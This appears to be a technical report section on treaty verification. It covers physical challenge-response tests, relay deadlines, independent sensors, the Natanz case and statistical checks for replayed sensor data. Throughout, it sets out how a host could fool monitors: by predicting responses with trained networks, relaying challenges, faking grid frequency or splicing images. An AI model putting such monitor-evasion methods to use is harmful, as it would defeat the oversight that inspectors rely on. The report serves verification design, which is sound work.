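A physical challenge is a random change that the inspectorate makes at the site, such as switching on a lamp in view of a camera. If the camera is pointing at the real room, the next image shows the light, whereas replayed footage shows the lamp as it was when the host recorded it. The response to a physical challenge has to pass through the scene and the sensor as well as the device, while a nonce tests only the device. Unlike a watermark, a physical challenge does not alter the monitored process.

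Some physical challenges still test only the device. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a detector whose material scatters laser light in a complex pattern. Before handing it over, the inspector shines a laser on the material at random points and angles and keeps the results secret. The inspector can later use them to check whether the detector is the same one, but not what is in front of it.

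A physical challenge protects against replay, synthetic data and relay only if there are too many possible challenges to record, the responses are too complex to model, and the deadline is too short to compute or relay a response.

### A storage room with turning mirrors

Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, tested the idea on a whole room. They were thinking of stored nuclear warheads, which make up about 70 per cent of the world's stockpile and which no existing treaty covers. The owners of such stores are unlikely to accept cameras or frequent visits.

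The room was a steel container 6 metres long, 2.2 metres wide and 2.1 metres high, with empty 55-gallon steel drums inside. A frame held 20 small aluminium mirrors, each on its own motor, and two antennas with no direct line of sight between them. One antenna transmitted, and the other received the signal after it bounced off the walls, drums and mirrors. A challenge was a set of 20 mirror angles, and the response was the strength of the received signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz. Setting the mirrors and measuring took about 0.4 seconds.

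The inspection works as follows:

1. The inspectorate installs the mirrors and antennas during a single visit, and the two sides seal the room.
2. The inspectorate chooses random challenges, measures the responses and keeps the list secret.
3. After leaving, it sends the host a challenge from the list. The host sets the mirrors and returns the response within an agreed time.
4. If the response is close enough to the one on the list, the inspectorate accepts it and deletes that pair, so that it never asks the same question twice.

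To compare two responses a and b, Tobisch and colleagues used the distance

d(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)².

Noise, temperature and humidity keep the same challenge from giving exactly the same response twice. Over four weeks, responses to the same challenge still differed clearly less than responses to different challenges. A change counted as detectable if it was more than three standard deviations above the average difference between repeats.

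By this measure, the system could detect a drum that had moved by about 1 millimetre, so it is more than sensitive enough. However, a movement of 7.5 millimetres changed the response as much as removing the drum, so the inspectorate could not tell a drum that had shifted slightly from one that had gone. The limit might also be too strict for continuous use. If the differences between repeats followed a normal distribution, a check every minute would produce about 175 false alarms in 90 days, so the inspectorate would have to wait for several failures in a row.

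### Recording or predicting the responses

Each of the 20 motors has 200 positions, which gives 200²⁰, or about 10⁴⁶, possible challenges, but many of them produce nearly the same response. A single mirror had to turn by 44 degrees for the change to be reliably detectable, so Tobisch and colleagues counted only eight distinct positions for each mirror. That still leaves 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, challenges. Recording them all at 0.4 seconds each would take more than ten billion years.

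A host could instead record a sample of the responses and train a model to predict the rest. Tobisch and colleagues tried this with linear regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and neural networks. The best was a neural network with eight hidden layers of 3,072 neurons each. They counted the system as broken once the average prediction error fell below the detection limit. This criterion favours the attacker, because many individual predictions would still fail.

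With about a million training examples, the network could not defeat a system of 16 to 20 mirrors, but its error fell steadily as the training set grew. Extending the trend, Tobisch and colleagues estimated that breaking 16 mirrors would take about 3 million examples, or two weeks of continuous measurement, and that breaking 20 would take about 11 million examples, or eight weeks.

Eight weeks is less than the usual 90 days between inspectors' visits. A host alone with the equipment for that long could collect about 19 million examples, so the prototype would probably not stay secure for the whole period. Adding mirrors should help a great deal. Between 16 and 20 mirrors, the number of examples needed grows with roughly the sixth power of the number of mirrors. If that continued, 40 mirrors would require about 600 million examples, or nearly eight years of measurement. This projection is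 rough because both figures behind it are extrapolations. Tobisch and colleagues cite a common assumption that better network designs improve such trends only by a constant factor, but a factor of ten would reduce eight years to about nine months.

Calculating the responses from the laws of physics looks much harder. A full simulation of the container would have about a trillion unknowns, roughly a thousand times more than the largest simulations the researchers knew of, and the host would have only seconds to run it. Inspectors could bring in crumpled aluminium foil or irregular metal foam to make the room harder to copy physically. A learned model is the more serious threat because it needs no description of the room.

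### What the radio test requires and misses

Challenges have to come about a minute apart, so that the host cannot remove something and put everything back between two of them. One a minute for 90 days requires about 130,000 pairs, which would take more than 14 hours to measure during the first visit. The inspectorate can shorten the visit by mixing in random challenges whose responses it has never measured, because the host cannot tell which replies the inspectorate can check. If one in ten were checkable, the measurements would take less than an hour and a half, but detecting a change would take about ten minutes on average.

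The host must not learn the list of mirror settings, but this is hard to guarantee in the host's own building. If a hidden camera filmed the mirrors during the first visit, or a motor controller kept the settings in its memory, the host could later measure the correct responses and store them for replay. The inspectorate would have to search the room beforehand and erase the controllers' memory before leaving.

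Radio waves do not pass through steel, so the response depends on the outside of the drums, not their contents, and the drums still need seals. A correct response also does not prove where the room is. Tobisch and colleagues suggest that the host could choose where to put a specially prepared storage container, but the host might then be able to move the whole container later, provided nothing inside shifted by more than about a millimetre.

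The method suits long-term storage in a room that nobody enters. At a busy store like the one at Rokkasho, every declared delivery would change the responses, and inspectors would have to come back to measure them again.

### Electronic reflectors instead of mirrors

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) proposed using radio to detect tampering with computers, but without varying the challenge. A fixed challenge is enough for a detector that raises its own alarm, but a host could record the fixed response and replay it to a remote inspectorate.

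The panel of 64 reflectors that Shaygan Tabar and colleagues put in a computer case could provide changing challenges without moving parts, and it has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible settings. In 2025 they named remote challenge-response as a promising use, but left open whether the responses would be hard enough to predict. They might not be, because if each reflector only added its own contribution to the signal, a host could work out all 64 contributions from about 65 suitable measurements. Repeated reflections inside a metal case make the relationship between settings and signal more complicated, but the inspectorate would need to know by how much.

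*Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) describes a version in which the verifier itself controls the panel, choosing a random setting before each message and checking whether the received signal has changed accordingly. At a treaty site, this would mean sealing the panel and its controller in the inspectorate's enclosure so that the host never receives the settings directly.

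### Codes and lighting for cameras

A lamp that switches on and off is too simple a challenge for a camera, because the host can fake the response with two saved images, one with the lamp on and one with it off. *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras* (Valente and Cárdenas, 2015) proposes putting a screen in the camera's view and showing a new random code on it every few seconds. The camera needs no modification. Software at the receiving end reads the code in each image and compares it with the one shown on the screen.

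The tests used random strings of 50 to 300 characters, as plain text and as QR codes, with 100 samples of each length. After processing the images, the software could read 90 to 100 per cent of the QR codes. It never failed more than twice in a row, so the alarm was set to allow for occasional failures. An attacker who knew this could send a few unreadable images at a time, which would hide about nine seconds of activity if the code changed every three seconds. Plain text was harder to exploit this way, because the software could measure how many characters matched. In a simulated replay, the error rose from about 11 per cent to 96 per cent, and a single old image was enough to trigger the alarm.

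A more capable attacker could cut the current code out of the live image and paste it into an old one. In one demonstration, an image-forensics tool made the pasted patch visible, but Valente and Cárdenas did not yet have an automatic test for it. *Improving the security of visual challenges* (2019) reports new algorithms for detecting this kind of forgery and new challenges that make it harder.

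A challenge that covers the whole scene is more difficult to paste in. Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, made a lamp's brightness vary in a secret pattern that looks like ordinary noise. Anyone who knows the pattern can extract from the video an image of the scene lit by that lamp alone. Objects added to the video do not reflect the lamp's light correctly, and cuts interrupt the pattern. Michael and colleagues argue that forgery remains difficult even if the attacker discovers the pattern, because the false scene must also have the right lighting.

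This argument is strong for a speech or an interview, where people move, but much weaker for a vault with fixed lamps and a fixed camera. Light from several lamps adds up, so a host with one recording of the empty vault lit by each lamp alone could calculate how the vault would look under any pattern. The host could follow the pattern with its own light sensor. The same weakness applies to *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025), which switches LED lighting between two colour mixtures that look identical to people. Its ten-second clips can carry up to 128 bits, enough for a full-length nonce, but having many possible codes helps little if the host can easily compute the response.

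The inspectorate could also change the camera's settings. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) varies the width of each image at random and suggests doing the same with gain or exposure time. Janssen (2021), in a student project, considered ordering a camera to move and checking that the view changes to match. These methods could expose an intruder who inserts old video into a network. But a host could resize or brighten its old images to match the new settings, and it would have weeks to record the view from every angle.

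### Commanded calibration

Many seismometers contain a coil that can push the instrument's suspended mass with a known force. The station sends a current through the coil and compares the sensor's output with the result recorded at installation. *SSI Calibration Module*, by Sid Ahmed, Moumouni and Doury, describes software that lets the test-ban organisation order such a calibration remotely and automatically checks whether the result is within specification.

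Equipment that sends pulses to a sensor to keep its measurements accurate could also expose a replay. The inspectorate would have to choose the time and shape of the pulses at random and keep them secret until the test. If the host were feeding a recording into the cable, those pulses would be missing from the data.

Seismometers are designed to respond to the pulses in a simple, well-documented way, so a host that can measure the current going to the coil can calculate the correct response and add it to the recording. Generating the pulses inside the sensor's sealed housing would make this harder. Even then, a correct response proves only that the seismometer works, not that it is still at the monitored site.

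The neutron counter at the plutonium vault could have a similar test. Suppose its enclosure contained a small neutron source behind a shutter, and opening the shutter added 50 counts a minute to a background of 100. The increase would be five times the normal random variation, so opening the shutter at random times would reveal a simple replay within minutes. But neutrons would also escape from the enclosure, and the host could detect them with its own counter and add the right number of counts to its recording. The inspectorate needs about a minute of counting to see the change, so it cannot set a deadline short enough to stop this.

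### Sensors that stop transmitting at random

Active sensors, such as radar and laser scanners, send out a signal and measure what comes back. If the sensor stops transmitting, the returning signal should disappear, so anything it still receives must come from elsewhere. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) presents PyCRA, a method first published in 2015 that switches the transmitter off at random moments. An attacker sending a false signal cannot predict when the transmitter will switch off, and takes time to react when it does.

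The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade. In one example, it took 35 milliseconds, while the attacker's signal was gone after 2. PyCRA therefore predicts the fading signal from a model of the sensor and applies a chi-squared test to the residuals, much as a watermark detector does.

Shoukry and colleagues tested physical challenges in more than 30 experiments on a magnetic sensor that measures the speed of a toothed wheel. At 10,000 samples a second, the method could reliably detect attackers who took 500 to 700 microseconds to stop after the sensor's signal went silent, and at 30,000 samples a second it could detect those who took 100 to 200 microseconds. They also proposed restoring the signal at reduced strength after each silence, so that the attacker takes longer to notice that the silence has ended. At a third of the normal strength, the attacker needs nine times as long.

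Later that year, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) reported in *Sampling Race* that they could bypass PyCRA completely. They attacked a medical device that counts drops, using a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. A digital sensor checks its input only at intervals, so an attacker who reacts to a challenge between two samples leaves nothing to detect. Faster sampling shortens the interval, but an attacker can respond by buying faster electronics.

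Switching the sensor off also has a drawback. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), critics objected that random interruptions could affect a car's collision warning, and other researchers proposed less disruptive versions. *Who is in Control?* (2020) describes a method that keeps a car's radar transmitting but varies its signal at random, which detected false signals with 98.9 per cent accuracy. If the 1.1 per cent error rate applied equally to genuine signals, a check every minute would produce about 1,400 false alarms in 90 days.

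According to *Sensor Security* (2022), PyCRA does not work on passive sensors. Most treaty sensors, such as seismometers and ordinary neutron counters, are passive and have no transmitter to switch off. PyCRA also assumes that the attacker cannot touch the sensor and that the measured object is genuine, but a treaty host can touch the sensor and may have replaced the object. Random interruptions are therefore worth adding to an active sensor in a sealed enclosure, but they cannot protect an exposed sensor.

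### How short the deadline has to be

Even a perfect challenge can be relayed to a genuine device unless the deadline is very short. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and no signal can travel faster. Let D be the deadline and t the shortest time in which the host could make the genuine device respond. The host can use the remaining time for the journey there and back, so the device may be as far away as

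d = c(D − t)/2,

where c is the speed of light. One microsecond of slack is enough for light to travel 300 metres, which allows a round trip to a device 150 metres away.

| Slack in the deadline | Greatest distance to the genuine device |
|---|---|
| 10 nanoseconds | 1.5 metres |
| 100 nanoseconds | 15 metres |
| 1 microsecond | 150 metres |
| 1 millisecond | 150 kilometres |
| 0.1 seconds | 15,000 kilometres |

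t has to be the shortest time the host could achieve, which may be less than an honest station usually takes. If faster motors cut the mirror system's response from 0.4 to 0.3 seconds, the host would gain enough time to relay the challenge almost anywhere on Earth. The deadline can still prevent a full simulation, which would take far longer.

The inspectorate cannot measure microseconds from its headquarters. A message takes about 50 milliseconds to travel through 5,000 kilometres of optical fibre and back, and a one-millisecond variation in network delay corresponds to 150 kilometres. The timer must therefore be at the site, in a tamper-indicating enclosure close to where the sensor should be.

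Signing is also too slow to include in the timed part. Instead, the timer can send one random bit at a time, and the device can immediately return a bit that depends on the one it received and on a shared secret. The device signs the whole exchange afterwards. Over 20 rounds, blind guessing would succeed about once in a million attempts. Correct, fast replies show that the device's electronics are nearby, but the host could still be feeding them a false signal.

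Most sensors are too slow for a physical challenge with such a tight time limit. A camera that takes 30 images a second may need 33 milliseconds to show a change, which is long enough to relay a signal to a place 5,000 kilometres away and back. Only radio, radar and laser systems respond fast enough to establish a location to within a few metres.

Longer deadlines can still stop old recordings and some real-time forgeries. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026), a method for checking that a camera is looking at a living eye, gives late responses a lower score because generating a false video takes time. *MoSign* (2026), which authenticates virtual reality users by their movements, rejected every replay that arrived after its window of about ten seconds. It treats live relay as "out of scope, as for any challenge-response". That is reasonable for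 a ten-second window, but too pessimistic for a system that can measure delays of nanoseconds.

### What the host has to accept

The host will weigh each method by how much it interferes with the site and what the inspectorate could learn from it:

| Method | What the host must allow | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and mirrors | A long first visit, a radio transmitter in the store, and no entry afterwards | When anyone enters or moves anything |
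| Codes on a screen | A camera, and a screen that the inspectorate controls | Whatever the camera sees; the codes add nothing |
| Coded lighting | Control of the lamps, and possibly a slight flicker | More about the shape and surface of objects than an ordinary image |
| Commanded calibration | Remote commands to the sensor and short gaps in its normal data | Little beyond the condition of the sensor |
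| Random interruptions | Brief gaps in the measurement | Nothing beyond what the active sensor already measures |

Commanded calibration, which test-ban stations already use, is the easiest method to accept, but it gives the weakest protection against a host that can reach the cables. The radio method requires much more but gives stronger protection. Tobisch and colleagues point out that it needs neither a secure connection nor tamper-resistant sensors at the site. The host also sends every response itself, so it can see exactly what leaves the building. Before agreeing to use it in a warhead store, however, the host would want to know how much of the room's layout someone could reconstruct from 130,000 responses.

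## Comparing the record with independent sensors

A host that answers every challenge to one sensor may still be exposed by another. Removing a canister from the plutonium vault raises the neutron count at the hatch, but it also opens a door, makes a crane draw current, shakes the floor and sends a vehicle out through the site gate. The host therefore has to falsify the records of every sensor that would detect the removal and keep them consistent with one another from minute to minute.

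### Keeping several false records consistent

Suppose the vault has a camera, a door switch and a floor vibration sensor as well as its neutron counter. When a guard makes a round, the door opens, the camera shows the lights coming on and the vibration sensor registers footsteps, all within a few seconds. If the host combined Tuesday's images with Wednesday's vibrations, the footsteps would no longer match the guard's movements in the images.

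A careful host would replay every channel from the same night, but this works only if the host can reach every channel. Any sensor it can't reach keeps recording current conditions. For example, a power meter on the lighting might not register a removal carried out in the dark, but it would show that the lights were off when the replayed recording has them on for Tuesday's guard.

This comparison requires clocks that agree. If two quartz clocks drift in opposite directions by two and a half minutes each over 90 days, they end up five minutes apart, and an inspector could no longer tell whether the footsteps and the guard were recorded at the same time.

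The inspectorate can also compare the readings with the host's declarations. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2022 describes systems that match declared events with events in the equipment's data almost in real time. These systems can notify the operator that everything matches before it takes an irreversible step, such as welding a spent-fuel canister shut. Inspectors can then learn of a mismatch while they can still remeasure the fuel. But the host makes the declarations, so it could choose a replay that matches them, and the comparison would not expose it. A dishonest host would also learn from the notice that its false data had passed.

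### What makes a sensor independent

For material that is difficult to verify, the IAEA's 2001 glossary describes a dual system, in which two devices cover each plausible way of diverting the material. The devices must be "functionally independent" and have no "common tampering or failure mode". Two different types of seal would qualify, and so would a seal and a camera. The glossary treats a second device of a similar kind as a backup, which helps when equipment breaks down but may do nothing against deception.

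The 2022 edition still recommends dual measures, but its entry on them doesn't say that they must be independent. The older wording is more useful to a designer because it suggests checking whether any single act would defeat both devices.

| What two sensors share | A single act that could defeat both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | Shielding the canister from two neutron counters | Add a camera, a scale or a vibration sensor |
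| Cable or digitiser | Feeding in false signals at one point | Use separate cables and electronics in separate enclosures |
| Power supply | Cutting the power and reporting a fault | Put a battery inside one of the enclosures |
| Signing key | Stealing the key and signing both records | Give each device its own key |
| Custodian | Having one maintenance team alter both | Let another organisation look after one of them |
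| Site | Working on both in private for months | Use evidence from outside the site |

Evidence from outside the site is the hardest for a host to falsify. The IAEA uses satellite images and compares one state's reported shipments of nuclear material with another's reported receipts. Every quarter, it sends states a list of unmatched foreign transfers. A host that misreported a shipment abroad would need the receiving state to misreport it too. However, satellite images cannot show the inside of a vault, and the transfer records cover only what states declare.

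Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cloth and analyse the dust, which can reveal past work with nuclear material. The host has no data stream to replay here, although it could clean the surfaces.

### How much one shared weakness matters

Suppose that a host has a 0.2 chance of falsifying each of three sensors without detection. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

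0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 1 in 125. Now add a 0.1 chance that one act defeats all three, perhaps because they share a digitiser. The host's chance of success becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107,

or about 1 in 9. More sensors with the same shared weakness would hardly help, as the following combinations show:

| Number of sensors | Chance that one act defeats them all | Host's overall chance of success |
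|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.018 |

Two sensors with little in common protect better against replay than five that share a digitiser, so an inspectorate with a limited budget should remove shared weaknesses before it buys more instruments.

Even 0.008 may be too low, because the inspectorate does not know how skilled the host is. Suppose the host is equally likely to be expert, with a 0.35 chance of defeating each sensor, or clumsy, with a 0.05 chance. The average chance per sensor is still 0.2, but the chance of defeating all three rises to about 0.021, because a host that can falsify one sensor is more likely to be able to falsify the others. These probabilities are illustrative. A real host would also look for the shared weakness first, whereas accidental faults occur at random.

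### Inspectors' counts and door cameras at Natanz

At Natanz, the IAEA had two sources of information that did not pass through the plant's control system. Its inspectors counted the centrifuges, and its cameras recorded whatever left through the doors. Albright and colleagues compiled the inspectors' figures for a module called A26, which had 18 cascades:

| Report | Cascades enriching | Under vacuum but not enriching | Disconnected |
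|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | At most 1 | 11 |

The 11 disconnected cascades contained 1,804 centrifuges, although some may have been intact. The cameras give a better idea of how many Iran removed. *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*, Warrick's Washington Post story, describes footage of workers carrying out crate after crate of broken equipment. Inspectors later examined each item. Two European diplomats with access to the agency's files put the number of centrifuges removed at 900 to 1,000 over about six months.

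Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that up to 10 per cent of these centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year. At that rate, a plant with 8,692 machines, the peak number installed, would lose about 435 in six months. The reported losses were roughly twice as high, so something unusual had probably happened.

Any display of the rotor speeds would have looked normal during Stuxnet's rotor attack. Stuxnet replayed the 21-second recording during the earlier valve attack, not the rotor attack, so the centrifuge losses of 2009 and 2010 are poor evidence of what the recording concealed.

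Stuxnet's code fits this type of centrifuge closely. It gives the motors' normal frequency as 1,064 hertz, the same figure a government official had given Albright's institute in 2008. Its highest setting, 1,410 hertz, is in the range where the aluminium rotors would break. This is strong evidence that the attackers designed Stuxnet for these machines, but not that it caused these losses. The number of cascades enriching had already begun to fall by August 2009. Inspectors who examined the removed machines could not tell why they had failed, and Iranian officials said the machines had been idle for months and needed refurbishing. Stuxnet remains a plausible cause of the losses, but the counts and cameras cannot confirm it.

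Inspectors who compared only the plant's declared output with the control-room data would have found nothing wrong. Production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the 11 cascades were going out of service. One diplomat told Warrick that the managers were determined to keep any drop in production out of the IAEA's reports.

Inside the plant, sound could have exposed the rotor attack, as Langner noted, especially if Stuxnet slowed up to six cascades at once. Albright and colleagues calculated that the motors might slow by less than 200 hertz in the time available, a smaller change than the malware's settings specified. If the hum followed the rotor speed, a drop of nearly 200 hertz would still lower its pitch by three to four semitones. Most people would notice that, but there is no public evidence that anyone at the plant did.

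Albright and colleagues mention in a footnote that each centrifuge also had a vibration sensor. These sensors were a useful second source during the rotor attack, which left the protection system alone, but not during the valve attack, which took over that system. A designer therefore has to judge independence separately for each way the host might attack.

Natanz shows the value of a separate custodian, but it was an easy test because Iran let inspectors examine the broken machines and nobody is known to have tampered with the door cameras. A host secretly removing material would target those cameras first.

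### Time marks that a recording picks up

A recording may contain traces of when it was made, including one from the electricity grid. The grid's frequency is nominally 50 or 60 hertz, but it rises and falls slightly with demand, in the same pattern across the whole grid. Mains-powered lamps flicker at twice this frequency, and electrical equipment hums, so both video and sound can pick up the pattern. Nagothu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Malicious False Frame Injection Attacks on Surveillance Systems at the Edge*, put the usual variation at 0.02 hertz either way in the United States and 0.8 hertz in India and Lebanon.

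The pattern in the grid's frequency resembles the public random numbers that a station can add to its hash chain, because nobody can predict it in detail but anyone on the same grid can record it. An inspectorate with its own record of the frequency can check whether video presented as last night's contains the pattern from that night.

Daylight is easier to check but less precise. At a latitude of 50 degrees, sunrise shifts by about two minutes a day near the equinoxes, so sunrise in a week-old recording would be off by about a quarter of an hour. Around the solstices, sunrise hardly shifts, and the check can't be used in the many vaults that have no windows.

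Weather can affect even a neutron counter. Part of its background comes from cosmic rays, and this part falls by roughly 0.7 per cent for each hectopascal rise in air pressure. If cosmic rays account for 10 of the vault's 100 counts a minute, a rise of 20 hectopascals would lower the total by about 1.3 counts a minute. The inspectorate would need about nine hours of counting to see such a small change clearly, so this comparison could reveal a replay that lasted all night but not one of 20 minutes.

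Comparing ground vibration records is similarly limited when the replay is short. Roughly 1,500 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more occur worldwide each year, and a sensitive seismometer on quiet ground can detect many of them from other continents. A day-long replay could omit about four earthquakes from that day and include about four from the day it was recorded. There is only about a 6 per cent chance that one would occur during a 20-minute replay.

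### Experiments with mains frequency

Nagothu and colleagues tested whether mains frequency could reveal a replay while it was happening. They measured the frequency from the hum in a surveillance system's audio, which takes less computation than measuring it from flicker in the video and does not depend on lighting. A small computer recorded the audio and the mains supply together, and software compared the two frequency patterns. Five minutes into one test, they replaced the live audio with an earlier recording, and the patterns stopped matching. The method also detected replay on a commercial camera.

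The results depended on the length of the sound clips the software compared. With 10-second clips, genuine recordings often failed the test. With 60-second clips, a correlation threshold of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, clearly separated genuine sound from replayed sound in the study's data.

Nagothu and colleagues report no overall error rate, which matters for a station that runs for months. Their software made a new comparison every five seconds, or about 1.6 million in 90 days. Even if only one comparison in 100,000 wrongly failed, the station would raise about 16 false alarms. They suggest waiting for several failures in a row before raising an alarm, which would help if the errors were unrelated.

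*Integrating 1D-CNN and Bi-GRU for ENF-Based Video Tampering Detection* (Lin and Zang, 2025) gives the most detailed error rates for video without sound. Lin and Zang trained a neural network to find breaks in the flicker and tested it on 4,000 one-minute clips, half of them altered. It classified 93.75 per cent correctly, compared with 78.2 per cent for an older method, and was 94.6 per cent accurate on duplicated frames. If its errors were equally common in genuine and altered clips, checking a camera's continuous footage in one-minute clips would produce about 8,100 false alarms in 90 days.

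Their method needs no separate record of the mains frequency, but it can only find places where someone has deleted, inserted or duplicated frames. A recording of a complete quiet night has continuous flicker, so the only breaks would be at the beginning and end of the replay. To recognise that the whole night is old, the inspectorate needs to compare its flicker with a record of the mains frequency.

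Some video has no usable flicker, for instance when daylight is the only light. *Detecting the Presence of ENF Signal in Digital Videos* (2019) presents a method for checking whether a clip of about two minutes contains the trace. Inspectors could run such a test when they install a camera, before relying on the trace.

### When the host controls the power supply

Nagothu and colleagues took their reference from the local power supply, which is reasonable for an owner who suspects an intruder. At a treaty site, however, the host controls that supply. The host could disconnect the site from the grid and generate electricity that follows the frequency pattern of the night it is replaying, so that the old video would match the local reference.

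An inspectorate can prevent this by recording the frequency elsewhere on the same grid, preferably outside the host's territory. Many countries in continental Europe, for example, share one synchronised grid. The altered supply would not match the outside record. However, the host could say that the site had been running on backup generators, which have their own frequency pattern. The agreement should therefore require the host to declare when it uses generators, and inspectors should look for other evidence that the generators were running.

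The host can also alter the recording instead of the power supply. It can read the current frequency from any socket, so it could try to remove the old flicker or hum and add the new one. Researchers have been publishing on ways to defeat this kind of analysis for years. If the station is offline, the host could have weeks to do this. Regular deposits of the station's latest hash would force the host to finish sooner.

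The host can measure daylight, air pressure and distant earthquakes as well as anyone, and could use those measurements to forge matching readings. Ground vibration is probably the hardest to forge. The host could record current earthquakes with a second seismometer nearby, but it would also record the crane and the vehicle that the host wants to hide, and the host would have to separate their vibrations from those of the earthquakes.

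Natural time marks are worth checking mainly because they are already in the data, so the host does not have to accept anything more. They can expose a simple replay, but an inspectorate should not rely on them against a host that knows about the check.

### What additional sensors cost

According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, the best combination of measures meets its objectives at acceptable cost and with "minimum intrusion" into the plant's work. Each new sensor gives the host something else to examine and worry about. A microphone that could pick up rotors slowing down would also pick up conversations, and a camera at the gate would record deliveries unrelated to the agreement. However, the 2022 glossary lists less intrusion and less radiation exposure for inspectors among the advantages of unattended systems. A host may accept another sensor if it means fewer visits.

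More sensors also produce more disagreements at a site where nobody has tampered with the readings. The older glossary gives 1 per cent as an example of an acceptably low false alarm probability. If three sensors each had this false alarm rate in a daily review, and their errors were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm on about 3 per cent of days, or two or three days in 90.

The inspectorate could reduce this by acting only when two of the three sensors raise an alarm, which would happen by accident about once in nine years. But the host would then need to falsify only two sensors. If it has a 0.2 chance of falsifying each one, its chance of success would rise from 0.008 to 0.104, almost as high as with the shared digitiser. A single sensor that disagrees with the host's account therefore deserves investigation, even when the other two match it.

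Every sensor needs calibration, seals, keys and repair. If ten sensors each work 99 per cent of the time and fail independently, all ten work at once only about 90 per cent of the time. The IAEA accepts the result of a dual system only if both devices have worked as specified, their data confirm the operator's declarations and neither shows signs of tampering. Even a lighting failure can spoil the result, and a host could wait for such a failure or cause one.

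For the plutonium vault, a second neutron counter at the hatch would add little, because the same shielding could defeat both. A camera or a scale with its own cable, battery and key would be better. Neutron shielding is bulky and heavy, so a host who used it to hide the canister from the counter would make the removal easier for the camera or scale to detect.

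## Searching the data for replay and responding to an alarm

An inspectorate can also search the readings it already has for signs of replay. The host doesn't have to accept new equipment, and the search works even at a station with a single sensor. It finds careless forgeries quickly, but a good recording may show no signs of replay, and a search sensitive enough to catch subtle forgeries raises many false alarms.

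### Repeats, loops and missing noise

The simplest test is to search the record for a stretch of readings that appears more than once. At the plutonium vault, where the neutron counter averages 100 counts a minute, two unrelated minutes have the same count about once in 35 times. Ten minutes in a row match another ten by chance about once in 3 × 10¹⁵ comparisons. A 90-day record contains about 8.4 billion pairs of starting points, so the chance of any ten-minute repeat in genuine data is about 3 in a million. If the inspectorate finds a repeat, somebody has almost certainly copied the readings.

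Small differences in timing can prevent an exact match. If the host feeds an old signal into the cable half a minute out of step with the station's clock, each new count combines half of one old count with half of the next. The inspectorate should therefore also subtract the usual daily pattern and calculate the correlation between last night's readings and every earlier stretch of the same length. In this example, the correlation with the copied stretch would be about 0.5. For unrelated eight-hour stretches, the correlation typically differs from zero by only about 0.05, so the copy would be obvious.

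A short loop, such as Stuxnet's 21 seconds, repeats within the replay itself. To find it, the inspectorate compares the record with a delayed copy of itself. For readings xₜ with mean x̄, the correlation at a delay of k readings is

r(k) = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ(xₜ − x̄)².

For random noise, r(k) stays near 0. If the record is a loop that has repeated many times, r(k) comes close to 1 when k equals the loop's length. Genuine readings also contain cycles, such as those from a pump that switches on every 20 minutes, so inspectors need to measure these cycles when they install the station.

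The third test checks whether the noise has the right size. Radioactive decay makes the variance of the counts about equal to their mean, so the ratio

D = variance / mean

should be close to 1. Over a day of one-minute counts, D typically varies by about 0.04, and an honest counter would fall outside the range 0.89 to 1.11 roughly once a year. A frozen reading gives 0, and counts with half their natural scatter give 0.25. The test also limits how far a host can disguise a copied night by adding noise to it. Random changes as large as the original scatter would raise D to 2.

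All three tests work only on signals that fluctuate. A door switch that reads "closed" every night will give the same readings for months even if no one tampers with it.

A long recording passes the loop and noise tests because it contains a whole night of genuine noise. The search for repeats will find it only if the original night is in the inspectorate's archive, which it won't be if the host made the recording before the station went into service or with its own detector. Synthetic data can pass too, since a random number generator can produce counts with the right scatter that never repeat.

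### Learned detectors at a research reactor

A forger may reproduce each signal correctly but get the relationships between signals wrong. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, trained a neural network to detect such mismatches at PUR-1, a 10-kilowatt research reactor at Purdue University. The network takes nine signals over ten seconds, compresses these 90 values into 32 numbers and tries to reconstruct the originals. It was trained only on data from normal operation, so it reconstructs unfamiliar combinations of values badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, the detector flags that time step.

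The data for developing the network came from 47 operating cycles of about an hour and a half each, and from 24 emergency shutdowns. In the staged attack, the reactor shut down while false signals showed it still running at power. Vasili and colleagues took 20 seconds of steady readings and looped them five times, which covered 100 seconds of a record lasting about 800. They replayed between one and six of the nine signals. The table shows the share of time steps that the detector classified correctly:

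| Error threshold | Normal data | One signal replayed | Two signals replayed | Six signals replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 93% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 98% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 86% | 91% | 98% |

At a threshold of 0.15, the detector was right for at least 96 per cent of time steps in every data set. This is a good result, but the percentages overstate how well the detector finds replay. Only 100 of the 800 seconds were replayed, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 87.5 per cent. With one signal replayed and a threshold of 0.25, the detector did no better than that. Even a detector that scored 96 per cent could miss 32 seconds, almost a third of the replay.

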